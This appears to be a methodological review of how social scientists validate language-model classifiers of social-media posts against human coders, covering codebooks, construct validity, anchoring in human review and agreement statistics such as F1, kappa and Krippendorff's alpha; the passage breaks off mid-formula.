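# Validating fine-tuned language-model classifiers of social-media posts against human annotation

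## Constructs, classifiers and human labels

Social scientists often want to measure things like hostility in political arguments, plans to get vaccinated, or emotions after an attack, across more social-media posts than any team could read. They usually label a few thousand posts by hand, train a language model on those labels, and run the trained model on the rest. Validation means checking that the model's labels measure what the researchers say they measure. People supply the labels used to train the model and the labels used to score it, so a consistent mistake by the coders can affect both sets.

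### One post, two correct labels

The correct label for a post depends on how the researcher defines the construct. *From digital traces to public vaccination behaviors* (Oh et al., 2025) defined positive vaccination intent as any expressed intention or likelihood of getting the vaccine in the future. It counted the tweet "I just want the COVID vaccine at this point", written by someone who wanted to get on with life, as positive intent, which fits that definition well enough. A researcher studying whether people follow through on their plans may require an actual plan, such as a booked appointment, and the correct label would then be "no intent". Similarly, a post that calls a senator a clown is hostile if the definition includes mockery, but not if hostility means wishing someone harm.

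Intent and hostility are constructs, which researchers cannot observe directly and must infer. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) compares height with socioeconomic status to explain the difference. Height can be measured with a ruler, though someone must still decide whether to include shoes. Researchers have to infer socioeconomic status from income, education, occupation and so on, and every choice of evidence is an assumption that could be wrong. People labelling tweets for intent or hostility also have to infer, and from less evidence: a line or two of text, often without the surrounding thread and always without the author's tone of voice.

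Researchers set out their assumptions about a construct in a codebook, which defines the construct and gives rules and examples for deciding whether a post expresses it. These choices can change the label a text receives. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four codebooks for "protest". The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project requires at least three participants and excludes online protests, labour strikes and events where the protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which tracks protests in the United States, sets no minimum size and includes both online and violent protests. A sentence about angry young people smashing shop windows is therefore correctly labelled a protest under the Consortium's codebook and correctly labelled not a protest under the conflict project's.

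Halterman and Keith distinguish conceptualization errors, which come from an incomplete definition, from operationalization errors, which come from applying a definition wrongly. A better model reduces only operationalization errors. In their simulations, raising a model's accuracy while leaving the definition incomplete made the final estimates less scattered but left them biased. They limit the argument to tasks where a complete codebook determines one correct label for each text. Hostility may not be such a task, since two communities may sincerely interpret the same joke differently.

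### From codebook to statistics

The study by Oh and colleagues closely follows the usual sequence and illustrates each step. They drew 7,000 English-language tweets a week that mentioned COVID-19 vaccines, from September 2020 to October 2021, for a total of 375,000. The three parts of their codebook covered the tweeter's own vaccination experience or decision, intent (positive, negative or none), and the sharing of information about the vaccines.

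Two coders then labelled 4,000 of the tweets. Both labelled the same 800 to test whether the codebook led them to the same answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.71 for intent to 0.77 for personal behaviour. The coders divided up the rest and settled disagreements by discussion.

The team then used 3,200 of the labelled tweets to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that they accessed in September 2024 and that newer models have since overtaken. They kept the other 800 as a test set, which is a set of human-labelled posts used only to score the classifier and never for training or prompt development. A model can learn quirks of the posts it was trained on, so its score on those posts could overstate its performance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*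 (Lin, 2026) applies the same rule to written prompts, whose wording should be refined on one set of labelled texts and then scored in its final form on another.

The fine-tuned model scored higher than both GPT-4o and the unmodified GPT-4o-mini on eleven of twelve measures. The measures were accuracy, precision (the share of flagged posts that were correctly flagged), recall (the share of true cases the model finds) and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), for each of the three parts of the codebook.

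The reliability of such scores depends on how many true cases the test set contains. The coders found negative intent in only 39 of the 4,000 tweets, so a random fifth would contain about eight. Classifying one more or one fewer of those eight correctly would change recall on that label by about twelve points. Oh and colleagues averaged the intent scores over the three labels with equal weight, so about a third of the overall intent score depended on those eight or so tweets.

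The fine-tuned model then labelled the remaining 371,000 tweets. It classified 9.84 percent of posts as personal vaccination behaviour, 2.07 percent as positive intent and 0.99 percent as negative intent. The team counted the labels by month and compared the counts with the number of vaccine doses given in the United States. Methodologists call this last step the downstream analysis, meaning the regression, trend or comparison that uses the classifier's labels as data. By this stage, the labels no longer show any doubt the coders had about a particular tweet.

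### Two ways to fine-tune, and prompting

A pre-trained language model is a neural network whose developers have set its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, by training it to predict words in a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on posts labelled for one task.

The older approach uses an encoder, such as Google's BERT (2018) or Facebook's RoBERTa (2019), which has the same basic design as BERT but more training. An encoder splits a post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer adjusts every token's vector according to the tokens around it, so "sick" gets a different vector in "sick child" than in "sick beat". An extra token at the start of the post also gets a vector, *h*, which researchers use to represent the whole post. In the standard-sized versions, *h* has 768 numbers.

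On top of the encoder the researchers put an output layer, which has a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* for each label. The score for label *k* and the probability that follows from it are:

s(k) = w(k) · h + b(k)

p(k) = exp(s(k)) / [sum of exp(s(j)) over all labels j]

Training adjusts the output layer, and usually the encoder, in many small steps to reduce the average of −log p(correct label) over the training posts. The trained classifier can return only the labels it was built for, with a probability for each.

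The newer method uses a generative model, which writes text one token at a time. Each training example pairs a prompt, containing instructions and a post, with the correct label as the reply, and training raises the probability of that reply. Because the classifier answers in text, its reply may not follow the specified format. Oh and colleagues had to write extra code to handle such replies.

Generative models can have billions of weights, and updating all of them takes more memory than most research groups have. Low-rank adaptation gets around this. The researchers leave a large weight matrix *W* as it is and train a small correction to it:

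W′ = W + BA

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many, and training changes only those. The method also works on encoders, but they are smaller and need it less. Halterman and Keith tried this kind of training in an earlier paper, *Codebook LLMs* (2024), and found that fine-tuning the open models of the time on human-coded examples improved performance by up to 55 percent.

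Prompting does not change the model's weights. The researcher writes instructions for labelling the posts, which may include the codebook, and the model follows them. In *Using natural language processing to analyse text data in behavioural science*, Feuerriegel, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) distinguish zero-shot prompting, which gives the model no labelled examples, from few-shot prompting, for which a few dozen are typically enough. They say that methods that train on text representations such as BERT's generally need more than 1,000 labelled texts. Prompting therefore takes much less labelling to start, but the researcher still needs a test set to know whether it worked.

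For validation, the biggest difference between encoders and prompted models is how they receive the definition of the construct. An encoder learns it only from the coders' labels, so if the coders drifted from the codebook, training reproduces the drift. A prompted model can receive the whole codebook and still give labels that follow the everyday sense of "protest" or "hostile" from its pre-training, a problem that Halterman and Keith raise in *Codebook LLMs*. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned their model on coded tweets and also gave it a revised codebook in the prompt, so it received the definition both ways.

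*Rethinking Scale* (2024) notes that researchers can run open models on their own machines, which protects sensitive data and makes a study easier to repeat. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model, and Oh and colleagues list changes between versions as a limitation of their study.

### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach give an example of unreliability in a statistical model that rated school teachers. One respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability doesn't change that fast, so something other than ability was affecting the score.

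Classifiers more often have the opposite problem of being consistent without measuring the intended construct. An encoder with fixed weights gives the same post the same label every time, so it is perfectly reliable in a narrow sense. A harder test is whether the labels stay the same when the encoder is retrained from a different random start or a post is reworded without changing its meaning. An encoder that marked a post as hostile whenever it contained a swear word would also be perfectly consistent, but it would be measuring swearing rather than hostility.

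Agreement with human coders does not necessarily reveal this. If the coders also relied on swear words, the classifier will learn to do the same from their training labels and score well on a test set they labelled. Jacobs and Wallach warn more generally that checking a new measure against one that nobody has properly validated can give a false sense of security.

### Six aspects of construct validity

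The vocabulary for going beyond agreement comes mostly from educational testing. Psychologists used to recognise three separate kinds of validity and treat them as interchangeable. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) argued for a single overall judgement, construct validity, which draws on many kinds of evidence and applies to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. On this view, the same classifier could support one claim about hostility but not another. Messick also named two general ways a measure can go wrong. It can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or too broad and also pick up something else.

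Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, brought these ideas into political science, where they counted thirty-seven adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity". They distinguished a background concept, with all its loose meanings, from the specific definition a study adopts, and argued that validation should test scores against that definition. Jacobs and Wallach later brought the approach to computer science, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied it to the evaluation of generative AI. They list seven aspects of validity, one of which concerns the consequences of using a measure. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, use the other six to audit how social scientists check prompted models, and all six apply equally well to fine-tuned models.

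**Face validity** means that a measure looks plausible on inspection. In the vaccine study, the coders found personal vaccination behaviour in 10.1 percent of their sample and the model found it in 9.84 percent of all the tweets. This close match is weak evidence that the model classifies tweets correctly, because misses and false alarms can cancel out in the total. An implausible total would have been more informative.

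A measure has **content validity** if it covers the whole construct and nothing outside it. Wallach and colleagues discuss text that demeans social groups, for example by comparing people to animals, objects or a disease. A classifier could catch the animal comparisons but miss the disease ones, and if those were rare, its overall score would barely drop. Scoring each type of comparison separately would reveal the gap.

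**Convergent validity** is agreement with an accepted measure of the same construct. The standard example is comparing a hostility classifier's output with trained coders' labels for the same posts, and Desai and colleagues found this check most often in published work.

**Discriminant validity** is the absence of a relationship between measures that should be unrelated. To test a hostility classifier for it, a researcher could collect friendly posts full of swearing and count how many the classifier flags. The vaccine study is a subtler case, because its monthly counts of positive and negative intent had a correlation of 0.77. People who want the vaccine and people who refuse it may speak up in the same months, or the model may have partly detected talk about one's own decision, whichever way it went. Choosing between these explanations would require checking the tweets.

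**Predictive validity** is a measure's relationship with an outside quantity that played no part in building it. Monthly counts of tweets about personal vaccination behaviour correlated at 0.76 with doses given, and both peaked in April 2021. This is encouraging, but the correlation uses at most fourteen monthly points, and two series that each rise and fall once can correlate for many reasons. Tweets about intent showed no correlation with doses. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the well-known gap between what people say they will do and what they do, but a classifier that recognised intent poorly would produce the same null result.

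**Hypothesis validity** is the extent to which a classifier's measurements match what researchers already expect from theory. Feuerriegel and colleagues mention research that measures animosity towards an opposing group in social-media posts to study its effect on engagement. If that effect is well established, a new animosity classifier should reproduce it. If it doesn't, the classifier, the theory or the sample may be at fault. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that the line between hypothesis validity and predictive validity is blurry, and some traditions merge the two. A study that tests whether animosity drives engagement can't also use that link to show that its classifier works.

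## Codebooks, example posts and human review

Before researchers can score a classifier, they write the codebook, choose example posts, pick the coders, decide what the coders can see while they work, and settle the labels of posts the coders disagree on.

### Writing the rules

A codebook has to define what to exclude as well as what to include. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse*, Stanley, Datta and colleagues (2026) looked for regret about COVID-19 vaccination in YouTube comments. Their definition included both explicit and implicit regret, such as a writer wishing they had never had the shot because their health has been terrible since. It excluded general remarks such as "People regret taking this vaccine", which don't describe any particular person's regret. Without that exclusion, careful coders could have labelled such comments either way.

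Typical examples show a new coder what a category looks like. Borderline examples are more useful for settling disagreements, because coders rarely disagree about obvious posts. *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification* (Bunt et al., 2025) gives a borderline example from coding reported speech in diaries: "my friend thinks the concert is going to be sold out". This is reported speech if the friend said those words, but not if the writer is summarizing the friend's opinion, and a coder can't tell which from the sentence alone. A codebook needs a rule for such cases, even an arbitrary one, or each coder will invent their own.

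Near misses, which look as if they belong to a category but don't, help in the same way. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025) used them to mark the boundaries between different things tutors do in a lesson. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) turned a codebook for human coders into instructions for GPT-4o by adding negative examples and tighter definitions.

Catch-all categories cause more trouble than one might expect. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) examined two published codebooks by having Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, apply them. One codebook sorted news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types. It defined "Other" mainly as whatever didn't fit elsewhere, and its entry for assassination covered any body found with bullet wounds, even if the victim hadn't been specifically targeted. The model labelled 30 percent of the "Other"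 cases as assassinations. The second codebook, for statements about European Union summits, treated remarks about what Europe "must" or "should" do as purely descriptive, but it also allowed politicians to claim credit for future actions, so a statement that did both fitted two categories. These texts weren't social-media posts, but a codebook for posts can have the same gaps if it includes an "other" or "none" label.

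### Coding in rounds

Coders find most of these gaps by testing the codebook. Two or more people separately label the same small batch of posts, compare their answers, rewrite the rules that caused disagreement and try again on a fresh batch. In Bunt and colleagues' study of Reddit conversations, two coders completed eight pilot rounds before labelling the full set of 1,500 exchanges for requests for clarification.

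*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) attributes much of the apparent error by both people and models to ambiguous rules. It recommends revising the codebook until clearer instructions no longer resolve disagreements. This is a sensible stopping point because any remaining disagreement comes from carelessness or from real differences in how people read the post, and more rules won't fix those.

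Through repeated discussion, coders develop shared habits that they never write down. Tai and Li point to the summit codebook, whose original team reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Outside coders who applied the published version reached only about 0.43. A model fine-tuned on the original team's labels could learn those unwritten habits, while a prompted model would have only the published text. A prompted model might therefore score low partly because the codebook is incomplete, and a fine-tuned model might score high on a construct that nobody else could reproduce from the codebook.

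The team must then combine several labels for a post into one, which is called adjudication. Oh and colleagues did this by discussion in their study of vaccine tweets. Discussion can correct a simple misreading, but senior coders may win arguments because of their seniority, not because they are right. Marino and Giglietto (2024), in *Integrating Large Language Models in Political Discourse Studies on Social Media*, paired experienced coders with less experienced ones to judge whether a model had grouped similar political links together. Each coder worked alone before the pair met to resolve their differences, which at least leaves a record of their initial judgments.

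A majority vote avoids this social pressure, but it hides how close the vote was. In Stanley and colleagues' study, three people read each comment, and they split two to one on regret in 398 cases. After the vote, those labels looked the same as the unanimous ones. A team that keeps the individual labels can later check whether its classifier makes errors mainly where people also disagreed.

### Revising the codebook after seeing a model's errors

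A prompted model can apply each new draft of a definition to hundreds of posts in minutes, so researchers can keep rewording the definition until the score looks good. Bunt and colleagues designed their study to guard against this. They tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on three sets of 1,500 hand-coded texts: diary paragraphs containing reported speech, Reddit exchanges containing requests for clarification, and hospital complaints graded by the severity of harm. They developed their prompts on 500 texts from each set and kept the other 1,000 for a single final test.

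The split matters because a new phrase may raise the score on the development texts by expressing the construct better, or only because it happens to suit a few odd posts in that sample. Researchers keep the phrase in either case, so after dozens of revisions the score on those 500 texts owes a good deal to luck. They can measure how much only on texts that played no part in the revisions. Bunt and colleagues put two thirds of the texts in the test set because prompting needs few texts for development. Fine-tuning studies usually put most of the texts in the training set. Oh and colleagues, for example, trained on 3,200 tweets and tested on 800.

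Replacing the researchers' technical term for requests for clarification, "other-initiations of repair", with "clarification requests" raised F1 on the development texts from 0.61 to 0.77. On the 1,000 unseen diary paragraphs, the best prompt for reported speech had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.77, which gives an F1 of about 0.81 for reported speech. Bunt and colleagues report 0.91 because they average in the score for paragraphs without reported speech, a much larger and easier class. Harm was harder to grade, and GPT-4o chose the same grade as the human coders only about a third of the time.

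The split didn't protect the human labels from the model's influence. While the team was still writing the codebook for reported speech, they noticed that GPT also counted verbs such as "promise" and "apologise". They decided that their definition should have included these verbs, so they changed it and coded the texts again. The change may well have been right, but it moved the human labels towards the model they were about to test. Bunt and colleagues warn of this loop, in which researchers fit the coding manual to the model's output and then treat agreement as validation.

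Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, turned a similar procedure into a four-step workflow. Researchers write a codebook, have the model label 250 texts that people have already labelled, revise the prompt after studying the errors, and test the final version on 1,000 other texts. In 2023, they applied the workflow with GPT-4 to 27 labelling tasks from published social science. They took the data from password-protected archives or directly from the researchers, to reduce the chance that the texts and labels were in GPT-4's training data. The median F1 was 0.71, but in nine tasks either precision or recall fell below 0.5.

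Revising the prompt helped only a little, and the true gain may have been even smaller, because Pangakis and Wolken measured it on the same 250 texts that had guided the revision. Their workflow also has a problem when the revision changes what the construct means, because the scores then compare model labels based on the new definition with human labels based on the old one. In that case, Pangakis and Wolken suggest having people label the texts again.

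Tai and Li explain why rewording often fails, which is that many errors don't come from the wording. Their procedure starts with the categories where the model does worst. A researcher reads five to ten of the misclassified texts in each and asks what the written rule supports:

- If the rule clearly supports the human label, the model made the error.
- If it clearly supports the model's label, or if coders labelled near-identical texts differently, the human labels are at fault.
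- If it is vague or contradicts another rule, the researcher rewrites it.
- If only a new criterion would settle the matter, the researcher records the problem and leaves the rule alone.

In the Pakistani data, coders had labelled near-identical reports of soldiers destroying suspected militants' houses sometimes as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on fighters. Tai and Li left the rule for these cases unchanged but rewrote the entries for "Other" and assassination, and on 1,045 unseen reports the F1 for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. They caution that this makes the codebook easier for one model to apply and doesn't prove that the new wording is a better definition. A change they designed around the errors of Gemma 4, a Google model, improved Gemma's score on the category it targeted but lowered Llama's.

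Researchers still have to choose which texts the experts read. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between models to pick them. Pangakis and Wolken ran GPT-4 several times on each text and found that it was less accurate where its answers varied. Selecting texts by either kind of disagreement saves time, but experts won't see the texts on which every model, or every run, gives the same wrong answer.

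Models can also help to write the definition. In *Tell Me What You Know About Sexism* (Reuver, Sen and colleagues, 2025), nine researchers of sexism each wrote a definition on their own, then developed one with GPT-3.5 in up to ten exchanges. Each expert picked the best definition GPT-3.5 had written and edited it into a joint version. GPT-4o then used all 27 definitions to label 2,500 texts from five existing datasets. The average F1 was 0.53 with the experts' own definitions, 0.77 with GPT-3.5's and 0.76 with the joint versions.

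This doesn't show that GPT-3.5 knew more about sexism than the experts. The experts' definitions averaged 34 tokens and the model's averaged 120, so the comparison is partly between a short prompt and a long one. The scores measure agreement with labels that other people made under other definitions, so an expert with a narrower idea of sexism would score badly even if GPT-4o applied that idea perfectly. On one of the five datasets, in which about half the texts were sexist, the three kinds of definition did almost equally well. We can also learn little about collaboration from the joint versions, because most experts barely edited the model's text.

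### Correcting labels or coding blind

People who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. When researchers report that humans checked a model's labels, it therefore matters whether the humans saw the labels and corrected them or coded the posts without seeing them.

In *What Users Say About Reimbursable Digital Therapeutics in Germany* (Kinast, Rohde and colleagues, 2026), researchers saw GPT-4o's labels and corrected them. The model read 4,380 app-store reviews of health apps, extracted up to five statements from each and gave every statement a sentiment and one of ten topics. Three researchers then each checked a third of the output against the original reviews. When one flagged a statement, the other two classified it separately and the group agreed on a final label. GPT-4o's labels matched the corrected ones for 99 percent of statements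 on sentiment and 95 percent on topic.

Those figures measure how often the reviewers left GPT-4o's answer unchanged. If the first reader accepted a statement, nobody else checked it. Kinast and colleagues acknowledge this and say anchoring may have affected the result. The labels may still be very good, because the sentiment of an app review is usually easy to judge, but this design can't show whether reviewers accepted the answers because they were accurate or because the reviewers tended to agree with the model.

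Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that showing annotators a model's labels can substantially raise the model's measured performance. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations, mainly about vaccine decisions in New York. Some saw no suggestions and others saw labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Without suggestions, a majority of the five people reading each New York excerpt chose 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With GPT-4's suggestions, the figure was between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the labels appeared. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when scored against the unassisted labels and 0.79 when scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

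The suggestions also changed the results. The majority of unassisted workers found people basing their vaccine decisions on data in 4 excerpts, while the majority of workers who had seen GPT-4's labels found this in 19. The assisted workers felt more confident but weren't any faster. Schroeder and colleagues used crowdworkers, older models and a deliberately ambiguous task, so experts judging simple sentiment would probably be swayed less, but they could still be swayed.

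Besides the risk of anchoring, reviewers who see only what a model found can't notice what it missed. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom expression and coping strategies in women-focused attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder communities*, used GPT-4.1-mini to find eleven kinds of ADHD-related difficulty in 3,383 Reddit posts. Two coders assigned categories to 187 passages that the model had extracted. Then two coders read 100 complete posts without seeing any model output, including posts in which the model had found nothing, so they could notice difficulties it had missed. A third researcher settled their disagreements.

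On the complete posts, the model had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.56. In a set of posts with 100 true mentions of symptoms, it would therefore find 56 and also report about 28 that weren't there. Someone checking those 84 reports could catch the 28 false ones but not the 44 mentions that the model missed. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the passage review couldn't assess missed content. The review also made the coding look easier than it was, since the coders' Cohen's kappa was 0.94 on the extracted passages and 0.50 on the complete posts. Deciding which symptom a passage describes is much simpler than deciding whether a long post describes any.

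The app-review study also missed any complaints that GPT-4o overlooked, because Kinast and colleagues calculated their percentages only from the statements it identified. They could have estimated the number of missed complaints by having someone list the statements in a few hundred reviews before seeing GPT-4o's output.

A model can still help check labels after people have chosen their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) showed annotators the model's labels only after they had made their own, and an expert later reviewed the disagreements. The model caught some cases that people overlooked, such as an Italian diner's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. *AI Annotation Orchestration* went further and hid from its reviewer which of two conflicting labels came from a person and which from the AI.

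Even this arrangement biases the result slightly if the expert reads only the disagreements. Every correction in the model's favour raises its score, while posts that the human annotator and the model both got wrong still count as correct. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements as well would show how common those shared mistakes are.

### Who does the coding

Coders bring their own views to a post, which matters most when the topic is political. Crowdworkers labelled 22 percent of the 27 tasks that Pangakis and Wolken collected, experts 37 percent and research assistants 41 percent. Readers cannot tell from such descriptions what the coders believed about the subject.

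Stanley and colleagues recruited 201 Americans, split evenly between Democrats, Republicans and Independents, and had one person from each group read each of 2,000 comments. The coders judged whether the comment expressed regret, whether the person in question had been vaccinated, and whose experience the comment described. Agreement among the three coders was moderate on every question.

Coders' politics made a statistically significant difference on only one of the three questions, whose experience it was, which seems the least political. On regret, Democrats and Republicans agreed slightly more often than Republicans and Independents did. These results are reassuring, but they cover only one topic and American coders who had volunteered for paid online work. The codebook also required a specific person's regret, which may have left less room for opinion than a looser definition would have.

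Stanley and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on 1,600 of the comments and tested them on the other 400. Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, open models that newer ones have since overtaken, both had an F1 of 0.83 for regret, averaged over the two answers. On the 398 comments where the coders had split, the final system, built on the Llama model, matched the majority's answer 70 percent of the time. It matched Democrats' answers 56 percent of the time, Republicans' 53 percent and Independents' 61 percent, differences that could easily be due to chance. If the 398 came from all 2,000 comments, though, the model had been trained on the majority's answer for most of them.

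Regret is rare, so Stanley and colleagues used search patterns and a prompted model to find comments that were likely to express it. This gave the coders enough true cases, but regret expressed in unusual words was less likely to reach them because both the patterns and the model would tend to miss it. If the classifier also missed those comments, its errors were therefore less likely to be counted.

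The test score is hard to apply to ordinary comments because the sample was enriched. The final system labeled 2,727 of 243,547 vaccine-related comments (1.1 percent) as expressing regret. If it wrongly flagged one in every 200 comments that expressed no regret, about 1,200 of the flagged comments would be mistakes. A test set of 400 would contain at most two such errors on average, so it would be unlikely to reveal the problem, but people could detect it by reading a few hundred of the flagged comments.

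### What examples teach a model

An encoder fine-tuned on random labels would learn nothing about the construct. A prompted model also has written instructions, so it's less obvious what labelled examples add.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) kept the example texts in the prompt but replaced their correct labels with random ones. The performance of the models of the time dropped only slightly, although prompts with correctly labelled examples did much better than prompts with none. The examples seemed to help mostly by showing the model what kind of text to expect and which labels it could use. If so, a prompted model would gain little from a codebook's carefully chosen borderline cases.

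A later test limited that conclusion. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* chose its example texts at random. When *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) instead chose examples similar to the text being labeled, random labels significantly reduced performance on almost every dataset. This makes sense because the label on a very similar post is a much stronger clue to the right answer than the label on an unrelated one.

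Newer studies show that even correctly labelled examples can improve a model's answers to one question and worsen its answers to another. Stanley and colleagues tested eight models on the same task with and without examples in the prompt. With examples, all eight improved at classifying regret, though some by almost nothing, and seven got worse at deciding whose experience a comment described.

When Bunt and colleagues used GPT-4o to find requests for clarification, adding examples to a detailed definition raised precision on the test set from 0.68 to 0.91 but lowered recall from 0.78 to 0.64. One explanation is that the model matched questions similar to the examples and missed the rest. The order of the prompts changed between runs, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. On these results, adding examples makes sense when avoiding false positives matters more than finding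 every request.

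## Agreement with human coders

Researchers judge a classifier mainly by comparing its labels with the coders' labels on the same posts. The usual scores are all calculated from a table of counts called the confusion matrix.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

In *Medical Mistrust in Online Cancer Communities*, von Bubnoff, Werner and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini to find mistrust of doctors, hospitals and the rest of the healthcare system in 101,963 Reddit posts. They didn't fine-tune the model, but the scoring works the same way for one that has been fine-tuned. Three people read the same 200 randomly chosen posts without seeing the model's labels or one another's, and the team took the majority's answer as correct. The published scores correspond to these counts:

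| | Coders: mistrust | Coders: no mistrust |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: mistrust** | 22 true positives (TP) | 14 false positives (FP) |
| **Model: no mistrust** | 11 false negatives (FN) | 153 true negatives (TN) |

The usual scores follow directly:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / all posts = 175/200 = 0.88

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 22/36 = 0.61

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 22/33 = 0.67

specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 153/167 = 0.92

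F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 44/69 = 0.64

Accuracy says little when one label is much more common than the other. A program that never found any mistrust would be right on 167 of the 200 posts, for an accuracy of 0.84. F1 avoids this problem by leaving out the true negatives, but its value depends on which label counts as the target. For "no mistrust", the same table gives an F1 of 0.92. Macro-averaging takes the plain mean over the labels:

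macro F1 = [F1(1) + ... + F1(K)] / K

If a classifier has F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.92 on two labels, their unweighted mean is 0.78. Some researchers instead weight each label's score by how common the label is, which gives 0.88 here. All of these scores describe the same classifier, so a reader who sees only "F1" in a paper needs to find out which one it is.

### Agreement beyond chance

Precision and recall treat one set of labels as correct. When two coders label the same posts, researchers can't assume either set is correct, so they measure how often the coders agree and how much agreement to expect by chance. Two coders who each answered "yes" for a random 3 percent of posts would still agree on about 94 percent of all posts, because both would answer "no" for nearly all of them.

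Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of posts on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. For each label, p_e includes the product of the two coders' shares for that label, and these products are added together. If we treat the model in the mistrust study as one coder and the majority as the other, p_o is 0.875 and p_e is (0.18 × 0.165) + (0.82 × 0.835) = 0.71, so kappa is 0.56.

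Two tasks with nearly the same raw agreement can have quite different kappas. For *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), two trained annotators judged whether texts were relevant to various kinds of social group. They agreed on 90.6 percent of the texts for age and 89.6 percent for body weight, but kappa was 0.81 for age and 0.69 for body weight. These figures imply chance agreement of 50 percent for age and 66 percent for body weight. The lower kappa for body weight seems better explained by an uneven split between relevant and irrelevant texts than by the corpus paper's explanation, which is that the two raters differed in how often they used the label. That difference may explain why they disagreed, but at a given level of raw agreement, unequal rates lower chance agreement and so raise kappa slightly.

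Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, which for two coders is the share of posts they labelled differently. D_e is the disagreement we would expect if someone shuffled all the labels and dealt them out to the posts at random:

D_e = 1 − [sum over labels of n(k) × (n(k) − 1)] / [n × (n − 1)]

In this formula, n is the total number of labels from all coders and n(k) is the number of times they used label k. With hundreds of posts, D_e is very close to 1 minus the sum of the squared label shares. Alpha also works with more than two coders and with posts that some coders skipped. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for redacting documents, gives the version for two labels. Each post contributes 2 × n0 × n1 / (m − 1), where m is the number of people who labelled it, n0 of them chose one label and n1 chose the other. D_o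 is the sum of these contributions divided by n.

### Rebuilding the coders' alphas

Oh and colleagues reported both raw agreement and alpha for the 800 vaccine tweets that both of their coders labelled. They published label counts for all 4,000 coded tweets, which we can use to estimate D_e. For intent, the counts were 84 positive, 39 negative and 3,877 with none:

D_e ≈ 1 − (0.0210² + 0.0098² + 0.9693²) = 0.060

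alpha ≈ 1 − 0.019 / 0.060 = 0.68

The same calculation for all three parts of the codebook gives:

| | Share of the 4,000 tweets | Raw agreement | Estimated D_e | Rebuilt alpha | Published alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal behaviour | 10.1% | 95.9% | 0.182 | 0.77 | 0.767 |
| Intent | 2.1% positive, 1.0% negative | 98.1% | 0.060 | 0.68 | 0.710 |
| Information sharing | 69.7% | 89.5% | 0.422 | 0.75 | 0.734 |

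Intent has a lower alpha than information sharing, even though the coders disagreed about intent on 15 tweets and about information sharing on 84. Random labelling would have produced about 48 disagreements on intent and 338 on information sharing, so the coders' disagreements were about 31% of the number expected by chance for intent and 25% for information sharing.

The rebuilt figures are approximate because alpha uses the labels both coders gave the 800 tweets before resolving disagreements, whereas the counts for the 4,000 tweets come mostly from a single coder. The 800 may also have contained slightly more or fewer cases of each kind. If about 27 of them expressed intent, rather than the 25 implied by the overall rate, the rebuilt figure would match the published 0.71.

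One more disagreement would have lowered alpha by about 0.02 for intent but only 0.003 for information sharing. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends reporting confidence intervals for this kind of reason. If we hold D_e fixed, a 95 percent interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.82 for intent and from 0.68 to 0.78 for information sharing. The two published alphas are therefore too uncertain to show which task the coders agreed on more.

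It also helps to look only at the posts where at least one coder saw the construct. If all 15 disagreements about intent were between "some intent" and "none", at least one coder saw intent in about 34 of the 800 tweets, and both saw it in about 19 of those. That is about 56 percent, much lower than the 98.1 percent agreement across all 800 tweets. The classifier was trained on these labels.

### Eight tweets in a test set

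A random test set of 800 tweets from Oh and colleagues' labelled data would contain about eight that expressed negative intent, and could easily contain five or eleven.

Suppose the classifier found six of the eight, for a recall of 0.75. The Wilson interval, which behaves better than the simplest formula when there are few cases, gives the range of true recall that fits this result:

[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

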